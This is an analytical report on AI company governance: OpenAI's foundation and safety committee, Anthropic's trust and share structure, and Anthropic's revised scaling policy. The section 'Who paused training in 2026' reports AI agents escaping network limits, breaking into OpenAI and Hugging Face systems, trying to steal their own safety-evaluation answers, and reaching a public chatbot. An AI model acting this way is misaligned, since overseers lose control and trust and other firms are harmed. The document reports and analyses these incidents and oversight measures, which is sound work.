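Under the version they accepted in October 2025, the commercial business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares instead of capped returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation but controls it through special shares. LAist quoted an expert who called such an active role for a minority owner unusual. A signed memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025) sets out most of the terms. The last column of this table gives a limit on each term.

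| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The foundation appoints all of them and can remove them | Most foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The directors usually decide which questions count as safety questions |
| Releases | The foundation's safety committee can halt one, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds | The memorandum does not explicitly mention halting a training run |
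| Information | The committee's chair can attend company board meetings and receives the same information as its directors | Managers supply much of that information |
| Major changes | California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a new mission or change of control | The memorandum gives no explicit veto |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | The memorandum does not require an outside check of the report |

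The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing duty Delaware law normally imposes on directors of a public benefit corporation. But releasing a model two months early affects both revenue and safety, and the directors could easily treat it as a business decision.

The attorneys general can enforce some of this. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major changes. A dispute over the memorandum would go to a San Francisco court. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, was still waiting for the company's first annual report and suggested what the report should contain.

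Fried told Gioino that the foundation's directors are not really more constrained than the old board was in 2023. He also said that Altman chose the current board. That seems too simple, because D'Angelo voted to fire Altman and kept his seat, though Altman has since been on the board that appoints new members. If the terms make it hard to sell shares to the public, Fried expects OpenAI to ask the states to loosen them. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, considers the terms stronger than earlier proposals, but says of directors with seats on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

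### The safety committee and its newest member

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. OpenAI already has one. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee became independent of management in September 2024 and gained the power to delay launches, where before it had made recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee reviewed the safety assessment for o1, which OpenAI released that month. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the 2025 terms largely confirmed authority the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). He would not say whether it had ever halted or delayed a release.

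OpenAI's leaders, not the committee, make the ordinary decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the leaders accept or reject them. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee must then choose whether to intervene.

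The committee's power over training is less clear than its power over releases. The memorandum lets it oversee both model development and deployment, and gives it an approval right over the company's safety-related actions. The committee could argue that these powers let it stop a dangerous training run. But the memorandum explicitly gives it the power to halt only releases, and OpenAI's most serious known incidents in 2026 happened during training and testing.

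Christiano joined the committee and the foundation's board in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human judgements of their answers. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Nine people then sat on both boards, and only he and Kolter sat on the foundation's board but not the company's.

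Delaware required at least two such directors within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. Under California's memorandum, at least one "current" foundation director, in addition to Kolter, will serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a newcomer does not satisfy that condition.

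In his personal statement on the day he joined the board, Christiano estimated a 4 percent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year, and 15 percent over three years. He said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

Some AI safety researchers who commented on the statement doubted that Christiano would stay independent. One pointed out that Christiano had apparently signed OpenAI's standard agreement not to criticise it when he left in 2021, and had never said so publicly. Christiano confirmed signing it, explained why he had not spoken about it and said he holds no shares in OpenAI. At least one critic found his explanation reasonable. He also works part-time for the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself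 from matters involving OpenAI.

### Who paused training in 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around limits on their network access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states said one agent was trying to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a brief by a United Nations scientific panel and reports that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

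OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The company said it was also slowing down because of early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

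OpenAI wrote that "we" had slowed down, without saying who gave the order. Under its new rules, an automated alert about a critical security breach goes to safety, security and research staff. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. This gives junior staff clear grounds to stop work without first winning an argument, but OpenAI didn't say who could overrule them.

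The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent that should have been using a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape, although KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected it to a different discovery. The pause ended on 1 October.

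OpenAI explained its decision by citing its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI had assumed in the safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce written safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The paper said the company had not yet reached its goal of full safety cases.

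Writing down what must be true for a run to be safe is a practical answer to Alexander's question, because it tells a company's staff which discoveries should stop the run. But OpenAI writes its own assumptions and decides when a repair is good enough, so the method works only if the company includes the assumptions most likely to fail.

Outsiders seem to have had little part in either decision to pause. Three organisations helped to review the Hugging Face incident, but none had the power to order a pause. The states' letter came two weeks before the August announcement, but OpenAI had begun restricting its models right after the incident. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the safety committee ordered either pause, although it may have advised on them privately.

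Both pauses were also limited. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Still, OpenAI said its new security standards had caused costly delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Toner called the August pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company interested only in speed would probably have done less, but OpenAI had just let its agents break into another firm's systems, so it also had legal risks and customers to consider.

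### A power that nobody has tested

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They want companies to name the person who owns each decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that others can check. They also want companies to prove that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or to say that neither has happened.

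OpenAI's managers have passed part of this test, because they have stopped training twice. Stopping also requires working equipment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed in the September incident. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Outsiders could check that figure if OpenAI let them watch a test.

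The pauses do not show what would happen if the safety committee ordered a halt and Altman disagreed. In the only public example of OpenAI's board acting against its management, the board fired Altman in 2023 and the staff reversed the decision. The committee's powers are now more precise, and its members could appeal to two attorneys general, which the old directors did not publicly do. These are improvements, but the company still depends on employees and investors who expect to profit.

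The committee's power to stop a release can have an effect even if the committee never uses it. Managers may delay a risky release because they expect the committee to object, and outsiders would not see this. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this. They say the most useful number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, not how many times anyone used the stop. The committee could publish that number each year without revealing anything about the models. The researchers acknowledge that their four requirements are untested. A company could also meet the requirements with a stop it had used only when it had little to lose by stopping.

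The committee could rehearse a halt by ordering a two-day hold on a finished model without warning the managers, while an observer from the California attorney general's office recorded who received the order and how long they took to obey. This would cost little and provide some evidence of whether the people running the systems recognised the committee's authority. It wouldn't show whether they would accept a six-month halt that threatened the value of their shares.

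## Anthropic's trust and the precedent of Ben & Jerry's

OpenAI began as a charity and added investors later, whereas Anthropic began as a for-profit company. Anthropic's founders chose to give it a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission, and the trust has the right to elect most of the company's directors. The closest precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors could overrule a multinational owner. That arrangement lasted about twenty years before it broke down.

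### The board that Unilever accepted

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a separate board for the subsidiary, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the subsidiary's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

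Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the two sides settled their disagreements privately for two decades. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who thinks OpenAI's directors defeated their own purpose in 2023, has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

In July 2021 the directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. In the public announcement, Ben & Jerry's objected to sales in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever had opposed the decision. Opponents boycotted both companies, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel.

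The directors had tried to end the sales. Unilever responded in 2022, before the licence ran out, by bypassing them and giving the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, in Israel and in the territory Israel controls. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025.

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute and that the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The dispute cannot explain all of that loss, because investors also disliked Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which became public in January 2022.

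### Whether investors should be able to remove guardians

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can pay directors more when profits rise, but has no comparable measure for rewarding any guardian whose job is to benefit society. If investors can't replace the guardians either, the guardians answer to nobody. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares will pressure them until they give in.

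Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. They have found three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, where guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit, and they count double trouble at the first two. Other companies with a mission-minded owner avoid the conflict. Patagonia, for example, has no outside investors, and the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk has aims close to those of its investors.

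Their paper is therefore favourable to what they call a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. They write that Anthropic has one and expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy it. Guardians who know that investors can remove them should be less likely to gamble with the company, and if they gamble anyway, investors can limit the damage by dismissing them.

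Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, though failing at two of them is a poor record, and the Ben & Jerry's board had worked for twenty years. Its directors lost partly because they had too little power. Unilever still ran the business, so it could bypass them. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the staff work for anyone else. These cases support giving guardians more complete powers, or choosing them more carefully, about as well as they support making guardians easier to remove.

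A kill switch could also defeat the purpose of having guardians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for six months costs investors $10 billion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, the delay is worth $100 billion to the world. But if investors would bear only 1 percent of that cost, the delay is worth only $1 billion to them. They would gain by removing the guardians over a delay whose benefit to the world was ten times its cost.

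Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians fully protected from investors. Their advice is more useful to someone buying shares than to someone worried about a catastrophe. Both should be concerned, though, by their point that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little if rivals rush to take the business those companies give up.

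How much a kill switch weakens guardians depends on who holds the votes. If removing guardians takes 75 percent of the votes, shareholders with slightly more than 25 percent can block it. A founder with that many votes could protect the guardians against every other shareholder if the founder shared their fears, but could otherwise help remove them.

Guardians are also easier to install before a new owner takes over. Ben & Jerry's won its independent board as part of its sale. Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for an independent legal structure, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google already owned the laboratory and was paying for its research, so it had little reason to agree.

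### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and went public on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's structure "novel" and divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills four of the seven board seats |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which covers the other three seats |
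| A | The public, and others including the founders | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

In late October the directors chosen by the trust were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and the trust's fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that before the listing, holders of common shares elected the Amodeis and holders of preferred shares elected Razavi. The founders' vote now decides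 all three of those seats.

The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent, unusually small for a founder who still runs the company. The founders' share has no financial value of its own, and issuing more stock does not reduce its 50.1 percent. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The trust's share has no expiry date, but according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

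Public shareholders therefore cannot force the company to put profit first. They also cannot force it to be more careful, because the founders can vote down a shareholder proposal for, say, an outside safety audit. If the founders have overestimated how much good Anthropic's participation does, the trust is best placed to correct them.

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes a condition on the trust's majority. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust chooses a new designated director, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

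Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee, which can contest the trust's choice. She may do so because Anthropic is a "controlled company", which is exempt from the stock exchange rules that normally require independent directors to handle nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

If the committee uses this power, the trust fully controls three seats, the founders control three, and the employees decide who fills the seventh. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That depends on the employees siding with the founders. Many employees joined because they worry about AI, and they may know more than the trustees about a model's faults. But many also own shares, and to side with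 the trust they would have to vote against the people who run the company.

### What changed after 2023, and whether shareholders can end the trust

Anthropic's outside lawyers described the original plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It would also get advance notice of certain major actions by the board. The lawyers set it up as a "purpose trust", whose trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

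Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that even directors who are legally free to consider the public have reasons to please investors, because shareholders normally elect directors and can remove them, and companies often pay directors in stock. Anthropic therefore intended the trust to elect most of its directors. The 2026 structure keeps this idea with a larger board, but the founders' 50.1 percent vote and the employees' shares are new, and they let both groups resist the trust in ways the 2023 plan did not provide for.

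The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors by a vote among themselves, though loops points out that the trust agreement may contain further rules. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. The founders have no announced power to dismiss a trustee, so replacing the trustees would normally require the trustees' cooperation.

Accounts differ on whether shareholders can end the trust without its consent. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that a large majority of stockholders could terminate it and remove the directors it had elected. But loops read the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, as Anthropic amended it in September, and found no such rule. Under that charter, the trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed.

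The two accounts can both be right, because the charter is only one of the documents that govern the trust. Under the September charter alone, the trust would have had a veto. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic calls the kill switch a "failsafe" and that its full details were not public. loops presumes it is in the trust agreement, a private contract that Anthropic had not published by early October. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online post by someone who obtained an earlier charter from Delaware, reports that this charter let shareholders change the trust's terms by a vote large enough to meet a "Transfer Approval Threshold". Most likely, a failsafe still existed in 2026, but outsiders could not see its terms in the charter.

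Fried and Reiter were also writing before the founders received their special share. If the failsafe counts votes as a general shareholder vote does, outside investors can no longer use it alone, because the public shares together carry at most 49.9 percent. If the threshold were 75 percent, for example, the founders would need only about half of the remaining votes. The power to dismiss the guardians would then belong mainly to the founders, whose judgement the guardians are supposed to check. Outside investors would keep more of their power if the failsafe counts each class of shares separately or counts shares by ownership.

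Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone else or disappears. KSL reports that even if a new holder had no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because Delaware's balancing duty requires little of directors.

### If the trustees wanted to delay a model

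Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and expects it to earn $5 billion in its first three months. The trustees and Dario Amodei have read the same worrying safety report. The trustees want three more months of testing, but Amodei thinks the safeguards are good enough. The case is invented, but the rules are ones that Anthropic has described or that were in its charter in October 2026.

The trustees would probably know about the problem before the release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links stronger model capabilities to stronger safeguards, and under at least the earlier versions, the company gave the trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards in advance. But the company's staff write those reports, and if they had missed the danger or played it down, the trustees might have no reason to object.

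The trustees would start by advising Amodei to wait. He could refuse, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The right to advance notice might not help either. loops lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model among the actions that require notice, but selling access to a model is not obviously a transfer.

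The trustees would then have to persuade the directors. It would be natural to start with Liddell and Narasimhan, two directors the trustees had elected, who made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Management may not have to ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a decision. Still, a board has general authority over a company's management, and a majority of directors could order a delay.

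The next table assumes that the three directors elected by the founders side with Amodei.

| Directors elected by the trust | Votes for and against delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four support the delay | 4–3 | Anthropic waits |
| Three support it and one seat is empty | 3–3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, so Anthropic releases the model |
| Three support it and one opposes it | 3–4 | Anthropic releases the model unless the trust can change the vote |

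The second row matches the board as it stood in late October. The charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Owning shares would be an unusual reason to disqualify a chief executive from voting on a product delay, since almost everyone who runs a company owns part of it. Amodei's critics might still say his shares gave him a conflict. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters reported in October, though all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes.

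In the third row's scenario, the trustees could remove the director who disagreed with them and elect another. They could do this on their own for three of the four seats, if they had a candidate ready. For the designated seat, Daniela Amodei's committee could put the removal to a staff vote. Organizing the vote takes time, and Anthropic could release the model before the result came in.

If the trustees won, the founders could not reverse the delay with their 50.1 percent vote, because that vote does not let them remove the trust's directors. They could try to persuade one of the four to change sides, or join other shareholders in using the failsafe. Amodei could also refuse to cooperate. The directors could dismiss him, but would risk a staff revolt like OpenAI's.

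The trustees could therefore delay a model against the chief executive's wishes if all their seats were full and all four of their directors agreed with them. They would probably be too late if they waited for a crisis before looking for the right directors.

### How independent the trustees are

Doubts about the trust's independence start with how its trustees are selected. Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees, and those trustees chose the next ones, so people the founders trusted have picked everyone since. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role might help preserve the mission. An open selection process could easily have produced trustees with less interest in the mission.

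By late October 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant. All four trustees have established reputations outside Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the company.

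None of them built a career in AI safety research, though one of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, did. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. Anthropic's announcements support him. They emphasised Bernanke's knowledge of economics and, for an earlier trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, law and international affairs. A company of Anthropic's size needs this expertise, and Stubbs may be well equipped to follow a technical argument. But trustees who cannot find the flaw in a safety report themselves must rely on somebody else, and the most knowledgeable people work for the company.

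Some commentators have suggested that the trust hire its own technical staff, whom Anthropic could not dismiss. This would help more than adding another distinguished trustee, because a full-time expert could read the underlying test results and ask employees about them.

A delay would not cost the trustees money, because they own no Anthropic shares. But the advisers in the experiment who were paid a flat fee still favoured their clients, and the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions. Someone who has helped to shape a plan for months is badly placed to judge it as an outsider. The directors who would vote on a delay do not have to be as financially disinterested as the trustees.

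Unpublished terms make all this harder to judge. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post from 2024, complained that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The founders control the general vote, so their dislike matters most, but the complaint is still reasonable. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was private, and so was a voting agreement that loops thinks might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. An ordinary private company can reasonably keep its contracts confidential, but Anthropic offers the trust as a reason to believe that its mission constrains it, and the public needs the terms to check that.

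The trust has used its power to choose directors, but slowly. In 2024 the plan was for it to elect a majority of the board from that November, according to a comment on the same post. Although it had the right to a majority from then on, its appointees first outnumbered the other directors in April 2026, when it added Narasimhan. They lost that majority a few weeks later, in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by late October.

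The trustees may have had good reasons for leaving the fourth seat empty. Few people are qualified for the job, free of conflicts and willing to take it, and a bad appointment could do more harm than a vacancy. The trustees are not publicly known to have blocked a release or removed a director, and Anthropic presented the limited release of its Mythos model in 2026 as the company's own decision. The trustees may have changed other plans in private. But they left the seat empty for at least five months while the chief executive held the casting vote, which suggests that they did not expect to need their majority soon.

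## Anthropic's safety promises when keeping them was costly

Anthropic's trustees have not publicly forced the company to give anything up, so the best evidence of its priorities is its managers' own choices. Almost any AI developer will say it puts safety first, because the claim is easy to make and may attract staff and customers. A company that cares little about safety is much less likely to turn down money for the sake of safety.

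Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's leaders put safety ahead of revenue. Such leaders would refuse a lucrative but dangerous contract 60 percent of the time, and leaders who put revenue first would do so 10 percent of the time. A refusal should then raise the outsider's estimate to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86 percent. But if refusing would attract enough other customers that leaders who put revenue first would refuse 50 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50), or about 55 percent.

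A refusal also proves little if the contract was worth almost nothing, or if the company had no real alternative. A developer without enough computing power to offer a new model to everyone loses nothing by calling its limited release a precaution. The strength of the evidence depends on what the leaders expected to lose when they chose, which may be very different from what they actually lost.

### An assurance that Anthropic never published

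Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous. In hindsight Anthropic gave up a large lead, but few people expected a chatbot to be that popular, so its leaders probably thought they were giving up much less.

Some people who talked to Dario Amodei came away believing that Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier forward. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation in October 2022 that led him to understand that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only models weaker than the best already available. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had the same impression. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted this description. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests.

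Some Anthropic employees have said that this was never a commitment, only a description of the company's priorities at the time. People do sometimes mistake a description of current plans for a promise. But Moskovitz was deciding whether to support the company, so a misunderstanding was useful to Anthropic, and Amodei had good reason to prevent it. It is unclear from the public accounts whether he was careless, changed his mind or meant to reassure people without committing himself.

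A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees answering criticism by telling him, on more than a dozen occasions, that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. They said the policy was an explicit commitment, whatever anyone had vaguely said about the frontier, and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

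Anthropic (2023) published the policy that September. The company based its levels of safeguards on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of harms such as a terrorist making a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Anthropic promised to work out how to recognise a Level 4 model before training a Level 3 one.

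Anthropic committed in its scaling policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

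At first, Anthropic had to give up little to keep the promise. It assured customers that the policy would not change how they used Claude or interrupt its products. It expected the difficult requirements to matter in the next year or two.

### Changes as the thresholds came closer

Anthropic loosened several rules after failing to meet them in full. According to Anthropic's (2026) update log, a 2024 review found that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The October 2024 version of the rules extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin that Anthropic said it could not measure reliably.

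The company explained those changes openly but was less open about two others. It removed its promise to define Level 4 in advance and didn't acknowledge this in the changelog until March 2025. It also removed its promise to prepare financially for a pause, and there is no mention of this in the changelog.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards. The standard was meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Of the attackers it might have covered, the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

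Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger of a Level 3 model was its potential misuse by large numbers of people, which was more likely to result from someone bypassing its safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier. When a company relaxes a requirement eight days before a release, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or exempting itself.

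Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and he is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that some people had understood Level 3 to require protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time the company had. If he is right, following this stricter reading would probably have meant delaying the release.

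Anthropic did adopt the other main Level 3 safeguards, though it wasn't sure it needed them. It could no longer show that the risk of its models helping someone make a weapon was low, but it had no strong evidence that the risk was high. It added classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. These cost money to run and sometimes blocked legitimate customers' requests. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy.

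By February 2026 Anthropic was having trouble judging whether its models had reached a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that its assessment was "more subjective than we would like". The decision made little difference. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

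### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The next thresholds mattered much more. A model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed security strong enough to keep out foreign states' spies. Anthropic expected that a model that greatly helped a state weapons programme would need the same. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching this point within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

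Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, though someone working under that pressure is not in a good position to judge that.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations still call for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low before a developer goes ahead, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

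Anthropic promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report giving its argument about how dangerous its models are. The roadmap's goals are public but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic judged its own success by comparing the system's results with those of outsiders it had paid to look for weaknesses. Karnofsky argues, perhaps rightly, that people work harder toward ambitious goals they can reach, but meeting an achievable goal is weaker evidence of a company's convictions than keeping a promise that requires a sacrifice.

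Anthropic (2026) said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

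Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". "Impression" is too weak a word, because Anthropic wrote that it would "commit" to pausing and had itself drawn attention to that part. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

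Others think the revision was about money. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was showing it was "open for business". But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and later in the week of the revision, Anthropic refused a demand from the US military at considerable risk to its business. Commercial pressure probably contributed, since a pause of several years could have ruined the company, but it does not explain everything Anthropic did in February.

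### Whether stopping alone would help

Anthropic's main argument is that the public should care about the total risk from all developers. If careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

An example with invented numbers shows what this argument requires. Suppose five developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If Anthropic stops, its 2 points disappear, so stopping does net harm only if the other four together then add more than 2 extra points, an average of more than half a point each. That could happen if they would otherwise have copied Anthropic's safety methods, or if Anthropic's customers and researchers moved to a more reckless company.

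Anthropic can point to some influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its 2023 policy, and California and New York later passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans. But Anthropic had this influence while it was promising to pause. Its example may influence others less without that promise, and rivals can now cite Anthropic when they refuse to make the same promise.

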